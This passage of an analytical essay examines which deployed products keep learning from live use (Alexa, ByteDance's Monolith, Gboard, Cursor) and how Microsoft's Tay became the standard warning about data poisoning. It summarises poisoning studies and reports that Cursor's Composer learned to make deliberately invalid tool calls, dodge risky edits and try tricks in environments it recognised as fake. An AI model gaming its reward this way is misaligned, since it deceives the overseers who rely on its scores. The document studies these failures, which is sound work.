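Studies differ on how many bad examples an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that the number hardly grew with the size of the dataset. If this holds for the largest models, collecting more data won't protect them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), however, cites a mathematical proof that misleading a model through its preference data may take a large number of bad examples. The two results concern different kinds of training, so both could be right.

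Kluss and Bunzel (2026) show in *Catastrophic Learning* that hostile data can also stop a continually trained network from learning new material and make it forget old material faster. The damage may affect how the model handles data it has not yet seen, which makes it hard to notice at the time.

Metales and Grabenheinrich found that their models absorbed 84 to 93 per cent of the lies in the stream when the program picked the claims that most surprised the model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each claim, the models repeated no more lies than before training. But Gemini also rejected almost every true claim that came without a source, so the models learned only 51 per cent of the new facts, compared with 86 per cent when a perfect judge checked the claims. An automatic filter can therefore protect a model that learns almost live, but a filter strict enough to be safe may leave the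 model little to learn from users.

Companies would need filters even without attackers, because users who click at random also corrupt the data, though less efficiently than trolls do. *Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that ordinary users have no incentive or obligation to judge answers consistently, and proposes estimating how attentive each user is.

### The case for letting models learn

Fixed weights have drawbacks. The Oxford initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant, trained in January, that has no information about software released in March and repeats a mistake after its user has corrected it a hundred times. Saved memory can help with the corrections. Retraining from scratch brings the model up to date, but it becomes outdated again as the world changes.

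Updating a model after release can be worthwhile in industry. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The machines produced too much data for the company to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual-learning methods, which updated the model for new products while protecting what it had learned about old ones, cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives that included simple online learning. But a maintenance model doesn't face users who try to deceive it, and maintenance has a much clearer measure of success than conversation.

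*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes three main remedies for forgetting in language models: replay, penalties on changes that would harm earlier abilities, and *distillation*, which trains a model to match the outputs of another model or of an earlier version of itself. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of distillation that trains a model to match the outputs it produces when it has worked examples in its context.

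*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares an adapted form of self-distillation with seven other methods on a model of 8 billion weights. The model learned three unrelated tasks in turn: software tool use, finance questions, and biology. Self-distillation was the only method that left all three scores at or above their starting levels. But when the researchers used it to train the model on facts that had changed in Wikipedia from month to month, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The adapted version used the model's previous weights as the teacher, so the original method might have done better.

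Of the methods that altered the model's weights, reinforcement learning handled changed facts best, but it did worse when the reward was unreliable, as in a test of predicting share prices from company reports. This matters for chatbots because users' ratings are also unreliable. Methods that only rewrote the model's instructions learned quickly but could lose their gains. One improved the finance score by almost 40 per cent, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Researchers can now reduce forgetting a good deal in some settings, but none of the eight methods worked well in all of them.

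### Which reasons explain which practice

The best explanation for why companies keep a model's weights fixed between releases is that they need to test what they release and be able to restore it. These would still be good reasons if researchers solved forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model trains on new data. Forgetting explains why companies mix old data with new and check for lost abilities, but a model that learns online could also train on a mix of old and new data. Cost affects how often a company retrains more than whether it can.

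Trolls, careless raters and private information make raw conversations poor training data whether a company trains on them today or next month, so these problems are a reason to filter the data, not to keep the model fixed. The poisoning experiments also support filtering much more than freezing the weights, since most of them corrupted models through ordinary batch training.

The delay between collecting user input and releasing a model trained on it comes mainly from testing, and partly from filters that rely on users' track records. Cursor's frequent releases show that neither has to take months, at least for a narrow product with a clear measure of success.

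These mechanisms operate whether or not anyone has heard of Tay. Researchers had described forgetting decades earlier, and Wallace had warned about sabotage before 2016. The engineering reasons are therefore sufficient for keeping a deployed model fixed, but this does not prove that companies acted on them, and the chatbot experiments described here came too late to shape the choices made in 2016. Tay's clearest influence in this research is on what researchers chose to study. Weeks and colleagues used it to justify studying toxic training data, and ten years after the event Metales and Grabenheinrich still introduced their work with a 2016 chatbot that "learned from users" and "was corrupted within a day", without citing a source.

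## Products that kept learning from live use

Companies kept building products that learned from the public after 2016, which is evidence against a general retreat from the practice. Amazon built them for voice assistants, Google for phone keyboards, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, for feeds and advertising. By 2026 Cursor was retraining its language models on its customers' behaviour several times a day.

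### Alexa's corrections

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is the most like a chatbot of these products, since people talk to it in ordinary language and it talks back. When Amazon announced that Alexa would start learning from its mistakes, the executive in charge, Rohit Prasad, said "we want Alexa to learn at a much faster pace". The alternative was to keep paying people to label recordings by hand.

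*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes the system. When Alexa mishears a request, some customers rephrase it, some say "stop", and some give up. The system groups requests made within 45 seconds of each other, marks each group as a success or a failure, and finds which later wording is most likely to succeed when a request keeps failing.

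In their example, customers want the album "Despicable Me", but Alexa hears a request for a song called "stickable me". A quarter of the time the customer's next attempt produces the same mistake, and a quarter of the time the customer gives up. In the remaining half, Alexa mishears the next attempt in one of two slightly different ways, and the attempt after that always succeeds. If R is the chance that a customer who starts with the misheard request eventually gets to the right one, then:

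R = 0.25 × R + 0.5, so R = 2/3

The misheard request never succeeds as it stands, so the program learns to replace it with "play Despicable Me".

Amazon ran this calculation on three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and updated the results every day. The update changed a table of requests and replacements, not the weights of the models that recognise and interpret speech. Alexa resembled Cleverbot, which also learned by adding to stored data. But Alexa's customers could only change which request it acted on, and couldn't supply lines for it to say as Cleverbot's users did.

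Amazon also blocked any replacement that did worse than leaving the request alone. In a test on live customers, the replacements cut the rate of failed requests by more than 30 per cent, and three months after release, about 12 replacements helped for every one that did harm. The harmful ones came from customers using Alexa in good faith. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* explains that if people can't get Alexa to play the song they want and often settle for the same hit, Alexa may learn to play that hit instead. For instance, it learned to answer a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" with "Carter Four".

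*A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, a later paper by Liu, Guo and colleagues, describes adding neural networks that can suggest wordings no customer has used. Updating these networks could take hours to days, so Amazon also had a quicker program that tried out replacements and dropped those that annoyed people. Over six weeks, the system rewrote just over 5 per cent of all requests. These failed about 18 per cent less often than the 2 per cent of eligible requests left unchanged for comparison. A model counted the failures, but people who checked a sample of 20,000 exchanges found nearly the same improvement.

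Amazon later trained weights from live audio too. *ILASR* (Chennupati, Rao et al., 2022) describes a system in which a large speech recognition model transcribes recent recordings and smaller models learn from the transcripts. The smaller models learn only to recognise speech, so a customer's abuse can at most teach them to recognise abusive words. The system deletes each recording within about ten minutes. After every round it tests the new weights and restores the old ones if the new ones make more errors, and a model has to pass a fuller check before release. Training on six months of speech from 2021 reduced errors by at least 3 per cent, and by 20 per cent on recordings full of new words and phrases.

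Privacy was one of Amazon's reasons for learning faster. Amazon Science's *reMARS revisited* points out that a system which trains on recordings almost at once doesn't have to store them or let staff listen to them. Privacy has usually slowed chatbot companies down, because they need time to remove personal details before training. Amazon avoided that delay because a machine wrote the labels, so nobody had to read the data first.

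Amazon sometimes understated the human supervision involved. Prem Natarajan, a vice-president at Alexa AI, told Tech Brew (2022) that "there's no human intervention, no human involvement". That may be true of each correction, but Ponnusamy and colleagues had set alarms to catch sudden changes and sent a sample of requests to human reviewers every week.

### ByteDance's feeds and advertisements

ByteDance's recommendation system, Monolith, does online learning in the full sense. It predicts what each user will click on or like and chooses what to show them. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe in *Monolith* how it pairs each user action with the information the system had at the time, trains on the pair immediately, and sends the new weights to the live model about once a minute.

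This is practical because most of a model's several terabytes consist of separate lists of weights, one for each user, video, advertisement or other item. A click changes only the few lists involved, so if 100,000 lists change in a minute, ByteDance has to send about 400 megabytes. It updates the weights shared by all predictions just once a day, preferably at night. The separation, which language models lack, probably also protects the model from forgetting, because learning about one video doesn't change the lists for other videos.

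ByteDance compared online training with batch training for a week on one of its advertising models. Online training raised AUC, the probability that the model ranks an item the user clicked on above one the user ignored, by 14 to 18 per cent. The gain was much smaller in a simulation on a public advertising dataset, where AUC was 79.8 per cent with updates every half hour, 79.7 per cent with updates every five hours, and 79.4 per cent with batch training alone.

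Liu and colleagues argue that feeds need to learn from live use because a person's interests can change from one minute to the next, whereas patterns in language "barely develop in a time scale of centuries". That is an exaggeration, since slang changes much faster, but language does change more slowly than people's interests. A chatbot can still write good English with six-month-old weights, but a video feed using weights that old would have learned nothing about today's videos.

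The Monolith paper describes safeguards against server failures but none against hostile users. ByteDance saves a copy of the model every day. If the model ran on 1,000 servers and had 15 million daily users, the failure of one server would lose a day's feedback from about 15,000 people, according to the paper. ByteDance may well remove fake clicks before they reach Monolith, but faking a click is about as easy as sending a tweet to Tay. Fake clicks cause less embarrassment than Tay's tweets did because Monolith can only choose among existing items, but it can still do harm by showing a malicious video to millions of people.

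### Google's keyboard

In 2017, the year after Tay, Google began testing *federated learning* for its phone keyboard, Gboard, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*. The method trains one shared model on many phones without collecting what people type.

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes the training steps. In each round, several hundred to several thousand phones download the current model. Each phone trains the model on its owner's typing and sends back only the changes to the weights. Google's server averages these changes, applies them and starts another round with other phones. After enough rounds, Google tests the finished model and releases it to everyone. In the terms used here, this is batch retraining in which the typing data never leaves the phone. The training signal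 is the word the person typed next. Users can turn the learning off.

*Applied Federated Learning* (2018) reports that a next-word prediction model trained this way did better than one trained on text Google had collected on its servers. Gboard had more than a billion installations at the time.

Google has since added *differential privacy*, first for Spanish in February 2022. It adds random noise during training and limits how often each phone takes part, so that the finished model would be almost the same without any one person's data. Google did this to stop the model memorising somebody's password or address, but it also means that one troll can have almost no effect on the model. A thousand trolls could still affect it, but Google also checks that each phone is genuine, which is meant to keep out networks of hijacked or simulated devices.

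The method was less private than it sounds. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that someone who sees the changes from a single phone can often recover the words its owner typed, and even their order. Google says it combines the changes immediately and keeps no record of individual ones. In June 2023 it released an American English model trained with encryption that prevents even the server from reading a single phone's contribution, as long as everyone follows the protocol.

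Google was still developing the system in July 2025, when *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) described combining it with text written by larger models.

### Cursor's coding models

Alexa's table, ByteDance's lists and Gboard's small models are very different from ChatGPT. Cursor's products are more similar, because they are language models that generate free-form text. Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day.

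Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned these key presses into training. In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

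A model that maximises its reward will therefore make a suggestion only when it has a better than one in four chance of being right. The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. This means programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

Cursor has to work fast because the calculation used in this kind of training is only valid for suggestions made by the current version of the model. After each adjustment, Cursor has to release the new weights to users and collect fresh reactions. One cycle took one and a half to two hours. According to the post, most other language model providers instead train on fixed data or paid ratings and release a new model every few months.

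In March 2026 Cursor described using the method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from live use and adjusts all the model's weights. In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's edits were 2.3 per cent more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor said it trained on real customers because it could convincingly simulate a programmer's computer but not the person using it.

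Training Composer on live use did cause problems, though trolls weren't involved. Composer often has to call other programs, for example to open a file, and Cursor at first threw away any example in which the call was invalid. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the penalty for failing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and the model has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at a hard task. A real attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6 points on average, while a broken call scores zero, so training favours broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as failures.

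Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because Cursor based part of the reward on the code that the model wrote. The number of edits would have fallen sharply if staff had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues are optimistic about such episodes, arguing that real users are harder to fool than a simulation and that each trick "essentially becomes a bug report". Models also learn tricks in simulated training. Cursor found more of them in a later version, Composer 2.5, after adding many artificial tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that the model sometimes recognises a fake environment and tries out tricks there. But Jackson and colleagues' argument holds only if users notice when something is wrong. Users quickly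 notice a missing edit but may miss a security hole for months, and some gave GPT-4o's flattery a thumbs up rather than objecting to it.

### Slower learners

Tencent's CodeBuddy also learns from programmers, but in ordinary batches. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, look at the code a programmer finally left where the model had made a suggestion. The program records the code just before and after the cursor. When the programmer moves on, it saves whatever is now between those two pieces, and another language model trims it to a sensible length for a suggestion.

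Dong and colleagues worried about "poisoning", by which they meant bad coding habits rather than sabotage. Their filters remove faulty code, malicious patterns, and passwords typed directly into programs. The data came from people working at Tencent Cloud, so trolls were unlikely. Over five months of improving the process, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Among outside customers it rose even more, from 25.0 to 37.6 per cent, which suggests that the model had learned more than Tencent Cloud's own coding style. One remaining weakness is that the code a programmer keeps may be a poor quick fix.

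GitHub, which Microsoft owns, offers a Copilot feature much like Cursor's Tab but improves it through separate releases, while Cursor updates its model every few hours. The two products have similar users and risks, so neither Tay nor the nature of the product explains the difference.

For general chat assistants, learning directly from conversation was still a research topic in March 2026. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) states that "we still lack effective methods" for it, and proposes one. A user's next message often shows what was wrong with an answer, so the method works out how the model would have replied if it had seen that message first, and trains the model towards that better reply. The method improved a model's scores when applied to a collection of real chats.

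*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that a released model "gains nothing from these interactions". That is an overstatement, since many companies train later versions on chats. But the paper identifies a practical obstacle unrelated to trolls, which is that everyday use seldom produces a score to train on. Cursor can count the suggestions its users accept, but someone who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel with a sister usually closes the window without rating the answer. If ChatGPT remembers the quarrel a week later, it is using saved memory, not something the model learned through training.

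### What the live learners have in common

Four features might explain which companies are willing to train on live input: how hard the signal is to fake, how much harm a bad output can do, how quickly the company can test and undo a change, and whether the public sees the output. The table lists a rough judgment of each, with Tay for comparison.

| Product | Faking the signal | A bad output | Testing and undoing a change | Who sees the output |
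|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa's replacements | Takes many customers making the same correction | The wrong song, or the wrong light switched off | Daily updates, and Amazon can block a single replacement | People in the room |
| ByteDance's recommendations | Easy, because clicks are free | A worthless or harmful item | Clicks show the effect within minutes, and ByteDance saves a copy daily | Each user separately, though one item can reach millions |
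| Gboard | Takes many genuine phones | An odd or offensive word | Google tests each model before release | The person typing |
| Cursor's Tab and Composer | Takes a large share of a huge number of requests | Faulty or insecure code | A few hours | The programmer |
| Tay | Easy, because tweets are free | Racist abuse in Microsoft's name | Too many posts for staff to check first | Anyone on Twitter |

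The difficulty of faking a signal is a poor guide to how quickly a company trains on it, since ByteDance has the signal that is easiest to fake and the fastest updates. Companies also use live learning in products that can cause harm. Alexa can unlock doors, and Cursor trains on data from its users even though Hillel and colleagues found that insecure code is unusually easy to teach a model through malicious ratings.

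The speed of testing better explains why these products kept learning from live use. ByteDance knows within minutes whether people clicked on an advertisement, and Cursor usually knows within an hour whether a programmer liked an edit. Nobody can tell that quickly whether a chatbot has given good advice about a marriage. All four products also differ from Tay in that their output is private, but privacy can't be the whole explanation, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private too.

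The range of possible outputs may matter as much as any of the four. Alexa's table only replaces one request with another, ByteDance's model picks from existing items, and Gboard offers a word or a short phrase, so hostile users have little room to make these products produce something shocking. Composer is the exception because it can write anything. Cursor runs a set of tests before every release.

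These features predict who trains on live input better than a memory of Tay does, at least outside public chatbots. A company that had learned from Tay never to let the public train its models would not have built Alexa's corrections or Monolith. But both explanations predict caution with a chatbot that posts in public, so we can't tell from these products which one caused it. XiaoIce is more useful on that question because it was a chatbot that mostly talked to people in private, and Microsoft kept feeding its conversations back into it after Tay.

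None of the makers' accounts of Alexa, Monolith, Gboard, Cursor's models or CodeBuddy mentions Tay. The Alexa team had the best opportunity to mention it, because its survey of similar work covers other talking assistants, including Microsoft's Cortana, which used customers' words, touches and swipes to estimate whether they were satisfied. Engineers mostly cite systems whose methods they can use, so the omission doesn't prove they had forgotten Tay. Meta's chatbot researchers, who expected strangers to misbehave, did cite Tay, but engineers trying to work out which song a customer had asked for apparently saw no need to.

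## How Tay became the standard warning

Engineers seldom mention Tay when they explain how a product learns, but security specialists often use it to teach data poisoning, ethicists use it to discuss responsibility, and journalists compare new chatbots with it. New America called the episode "a parable of machine learning gone wrong". The evidence from March 2016 points much more strongly to an echo command and bad starting data than to the usual story, in which trolls taught Tay to be racist by talking to it. Writers left out doubts about that story as it passed from one group of them to the next.

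### From the press to the journals

Some of the first reports were more careful than later ones. The day after the launch, Fortune attributed at least part of the trouble to a design that repeated users' statements. Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* distinguished these repeated statements from the posts Tay had composed, which it blamed on "some data that she was trained on". That phrase could easily mean data from before the launch.

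By 27 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) had given a simpler account, in which Tay learned to talk by "analyzing and incorporating the language of tweets" that people sent it, and trolls took advantage. This account was consistent with Microsoft's advertising and could be told in one sentence. Some accounts still mentioned the echo command, including Mind Matters (2018), which reprinted The Verge's passage about it, but writers who gave Tay only one line had no room to include it.

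The first substantial academic study of Tay was about its users. For *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each by a different person, from the two weeks after the launch and sorted them by theme. Some people saw Tay as a victim of human nastiness ("It takes a village to raise a child"), while others saw it as a threat and brought up the Terminator films. Neff and Nagy thought neither view explained much. They argued that Tay's behaviour came from the program and its users together, and called this "symbiotic agency". Their main evidence was XiaoIce, which they believed ran on similar code and had behaved well on Chinese networks.

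Neff and Nagy say they did not set out "to show the inner workings of Tay" or to explain why it became antisocial. Their description of its design comes largely from an article by the head of the XiaoIce team. According to that article, Tay and XiaoIce both stored and searched "conversational scenarios" and used them to rank possible answers, which is closer to Cleverbot than to a model that updates its weights. But Neff and Nagy also write that Tay's "learning algorithms replicated the worst racism and sexism of Twitter very quickly". A reader who missed the disclaimer could easily cite the paper as evidence of live learning, and at least one group of researchers later did.

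Neff and Nagy argue that what people imagine a technology can do affects how they use it, and they quote the scholar Ed Finn's remark that "we tend to confuse the imaginary algorithm with the real". They were writing about Twitter users, but the idea also helps to explain Tay's later reputation. A company that read about Tay and then decided what to build next would also have been relying on an imagined algorithm.

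In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) focus more on the developers. They define learning software as "any software that changes its program in response to its interactions". The code of ordinary software is fixed at release, so someone can usually trace an error to the code and fix it. Learning software changes while it runs, so its developers cannot know in advance how it will behave and may be unable to explain its behaviour afterwards. But they know it is unpredictable, so they should expect surprises. On this argument, Peter Lee's explanation that Microsoft had failed to foresee this specific attack does not excuse the company.

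Miller and colleagues want developers to control what such software first learns from, to test it on volunteers, and to filter more and wait longer before it affects the public. They propose review boards like those that approve university experiments on people. They also argue that the public would have seen none of the offensive posts if staff had monitored Tay during its first 24 hours. Such monitoring would have slowed Tay down a great deal.

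They do not ask companies to stop learning from the public. They come closest in a passage from their own 2011 work, which says that artificial agents should be "boringly predictable" and that developers should restrict code that modifies itself. Tay therefore confirmed an opinion they already held.

Their argument applies to Tay only if Tay was learning software, an assumption they took from Lee's apology and press reports. They do not discuss the echo command. If the worst posts came from a command that somebody forgot to remove, the fault was in ordinary fixed code, and ordinary testing could have found it. Microsoft would then have had even less of an excuse. Bryson (2016) had already made a version of this criticism that does not depend on how Tay learned, writing in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that the company "should have known better" because the established state of the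 art was of a higher standard. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) continued the debate over blame.

### How the echo command became an attack on training data

Security specialists linked Tay to poisoning, a type of attack on machine learning. In February 2020, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, based on interviews with 28 organisations, mostly in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. They asked each organisation which attack from a list would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, and six chose theft of the model, the next most common answer. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.) The researchers suggested that poisoning had caught companies' attention "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay". A medium-sized financial technology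 firm that used machine learning to recommend products told them it was worried about an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay".

Siva Kumar and colleagues also found that few developers knew much about such attacks, and proposed a public catalogue of them, preferably by extending one that MITRE already ran for ordinary hacking. Microsoft and MITRE released such a catalogue, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, that October. The catalogue's case studies included the "Microsoft Tay poisoning", according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks*.

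An early version of the entry survives in *Case Studies Page*, a copy of the catalogue's documentation. It describes ordinary Twitter users coordinating to exploit a feedback loop, which poisoned the training data and made Tay produce "more reprehensible material". It does not mention "repeat after me". Its two sources are Lee's apology and the 2019 IEEE Spectrum article. Lee had not explained the vulnerability, so the claim about training data must rest mainly on the article.

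The catalogue is now called ATLAS, and the entry has become more detailed. In its 2026 wording, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) names 4chan users as the attackers and gives the echo command as their method. Its main claims compare with the evidence from the time as follows:

| Claim in the 2026 entry | Evidence from the time |
|---|---|
| Earlier chatbots used pre-programmed scripts | Cleverbot and SimSimi had been reusing their users' words for years |
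| Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data | Microsoft's advertising suggested this, but the company never described the method |
| Users skewed the data with "repeat after me" | Russell Thomas made this claim on his blog, then withdrew it the same day after finding no case of reuse |
| Tay then repeated the language to innocent users without prompting | Tay did write some offensive posts unprompted, but nobody has traced one to an earlier user |

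The third claim matters most because it connects the echo attack to the abuse that Tay posted unprompted. IEEE Spectrum had reported both without connecting them. According to the current entry, the echoes put the trolls' language into Tay's data, which is the theory that Thomas dropped.

MITRE now lists four references instead of two. The additions are entries in two other catalogues, the AI Incident Database and AVID. They make the claim look better supported, but the incident database's material on Tay includes a copy of an IEEE Spectrum article that MITRE already cited.

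The best reason to trust the entry is Microsoft's part in it. When Microsoft announced the catalogue, it wrote that it and MITRE had "vetted" the attacks as effective against working systems, and the current entry names Microsoft as the reporter of the incident. Somebody on the security team may have asked the people who built Tay, but the entry contains no detail that the press had not already published. In the early version, Tay's case study has only the two links, while several others credit the people who reported them. The compilers also had reason to include Tay whatever its exact mechanism, because only one other of the 11 early case studies was about poisoning and they wanted examples that ranged from professional attackers to average users.

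The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses Tay in much the same way. The 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning presents the bot as the first real-world example of poisoning. When NIST announced the previous edition in January 2024, it illustrated poisoning with an unnamed chatbot that matches the popular account of Tay: it picks up bad language because attackers have slipped plenty of it into conversation records. The hypothetical example is sound, since Weeks and colleagues had shown by experiment that such an attack can work.

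### Five later retellings

Once the story was in the journals and catalogues, other writers could use it without investigating it again. Five works from different fields show how they used it. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) is a survey of practical problems, and *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) is entirely about Tay. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) is about AI governance, *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) is about the effects of chatbots on the web, and eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* is a chapter in an open textbook.

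| Work | What went wrong with Tay | The lesson |
|---|---|---|
| *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* | A coordinated group exploited a feedback loop | Poisoning is a particular danger for models that keep training on new data |
| Rivas and colleagues | Tay trained itself on every new conversation | Filter what users type, and choose a better-moderated platform than Twitter |
| *Decoding the Black Box* | Users exploited weaknesses in its learning algorithm | AI systems need oversight and protection against poisoning |
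| *Large Language Models as Search Engines* | Conversations with trolls made it post abuse | Language models may take in false or harmful text from the web |
| eCampusOntario | Malicious users manipulated its learning process | Poisoned data has real consequences |

Microsoft has not published a document that describes live updates to Tay, so none of the five could cite one. Both 2025 papers cite newspaper articles from March 2016, as Weeks and colleagues had done.

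Rivas and colleagues give the most specific account. They write that Microsoft saved each new conversation in a database and that "the model trained itself based on that conversation", which fairly describes online learning. They cite Neff and Nagy for this, but Neff and Nagy describe only a store of conversations and say they are not trying to explain the bot. Rivas and colleagues also state, without a source, that when a user said "repeat after me", Tay would both repeat the phrase that followed and learn it.

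The same paper shows how retellings compress the timeline. Rivas and colleagues write that Tay went from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", but the timestamps in their table put the two tweets more than 12 hours apart. They also attribute Tay's tweet about smoking cannabis in front of the police to users' bad influence on launch day, though Tay posted it a week later, after Microsoft accidentally switched the bot back on.

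The five papers in the table draw more varied lessons from Tay than the standard story does. Only the survey of deployment connects Tay specifically with models that keep updating, and it does not recommend that companies stop updating them. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* moves from Tay to troll farms, whose web pages could get into the training data of even a model that never learns from conversations. Rivas and colleagues call user inputs "a necessity" and want better filters so that bots can keep learning from them. The five papers give engineers reason to worry about bad data, but none tells them to freeze a model's weights.

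### Google's unreleased chatbots

A more specific claim is that Tay frightened Google into keeping its chatbots to itself. When Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, in January 2020, its researchers wrote that they were not releasing a public demonstration because such models are hard to make safe and unbiased. They did not give Tay as a reason. LaMDA, Meena's larger successor, followed in 2021, but Google did not let the public try it until August 2022, and then only in limited demonstrations.

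In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more cautiously. In March 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google executives had repeatedly turned down the researchers who wanted to release the chatbot, saying at least once that it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Reporters also cited the risk to Google's search business, since a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves fewer chances to show ads.

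The comparison with Tay came from journalists. The Washington Post, for example, wrote in January 2023 that technology giants had been wary since public failures such as Tay. This is a reasonable inference, because executives who worried about their company's reputation in 2020 must have known what had happened to Microsoft's. But Google had also had an embarrassment of its own in 2015, when its photo service labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, a case that Miller and colleagues discuss alongside Tay.

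Fear of another Tay may have delayed Google's public chatbot by three years, but that decision was about release, not training. Google had trained Meena on a fixed collection of public conversations from social media, and it refined LaMDA with ratings from crowdworkers. Neither model would have begun learning live if Google had let everyone use it. When Google opened a chatbot based on LaMDA to the public, as Bard in March 2023, it told users that it would use their conversations to improve its products. Google is also one of the six companies that King, Klyman and colleagues found feeding users' inputs back into their models.

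### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on X, formerly Twitter. Many reporters compared it with Tay, which had posted similar material on the same website. Anyone who knew the usual story about Tay would have guessed that trolls had retrained Grok.

xAI gave a different explanation four days later. It blamed an update to the software around the model, and said the language model itself was not the cause. The update had added old instructions to Grok's context, telling it to be blunt, not to mind offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When a post was extremist, Grok therefore tended to be extremist too. The faulty instructions were active for 16 hours, by coincidence about as long as Tay's first run. xAI removed them and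 did not need to retrain the model to do so.

By xAI's account, users influenced Grok through its context, and its weights did not change. That makes Grok quite similar to the Tay that Thomas and Ottenheimer described, a bot that repeated hostile people's words back to them, and unlike the Tay in MITRE's catalogue. xAI's explanation deserves some caution, because the company had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text rather than its model, and outsiders could not check the explanation. It is also incomplete. An instruction to match a post's tone produces praise for Hitler only if the model has learned how such praise sounds. xAI trains Grok partly on public posts from X, but that training happened before the update.

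The comparison with Tay was therefore useful for predicting that a chatbot posting under its maker's name among hostile strangers could go badly wrong, but it was a poor guide to the cause. Freezing the model's weights, the usual lesson drawn from Tay, would have given a company no protection against this failure.

### The case for the story

Defenders of the story can reply that an inaccurate warning can still be useful. A team that believes trolls poisoned Tay's training data will probably check what its own users type before training on it. That is good practice whether or not Tay ever trained on a tweet, because the experiments with BlenderBot and other chatbots show that the danger is real. Few engineers have time to study the dispute between Smerity and IEEE Spectrum, and a single memorable case may help them more than a careful review of the evidence. The story also gave security teams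 a name for the problem when, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues, only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

Chatbot designers may also act on the story of Tay without citing it, because they already know it. A research paper is unlikely to record that a manager rejected an idea by mentioning Tay. On this view, the absence of Tay from OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers is what one would expect if everyone had absorbed the lesson.

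This argument is weak because it is hard to test. If companies count as evidence of Tay's influence whether or not they mention Tay, no record could contradict it. Anyone making the argument also has to explain why the supposed taboo had so little effect on people who certainly knew the story. Meta's researchers cited Tay and went on collecting training data from the public, and Microsoft kept feeding XiaoIce's conversations back into the system.

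An inaccurate warning can also lead people to the wrong remedy. People who think Tay failed because it learned from users may feel safe with a model that doesn't learn from them, and overlook the risks of an echo command, a careless system prompt or a search result. Blaming trolls may lead people to look only for deliberate attacks, but ChatGPT became sycophantic partly because of its users' ratings, when nobody was attacking it.

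The best evidence for the story is the financial technology firm in the 2020 interviews, which had no part in Tay but thought of the bot when it considered its own risks. However, the firm was worried about what its system might recommend to customers, and the interview does not record whether it changed anything. Among all the organisations interviewed, Siva Kumar and colleagues found only three that were securing their machine learning systems and only six that were ready to assign staff to the problem.
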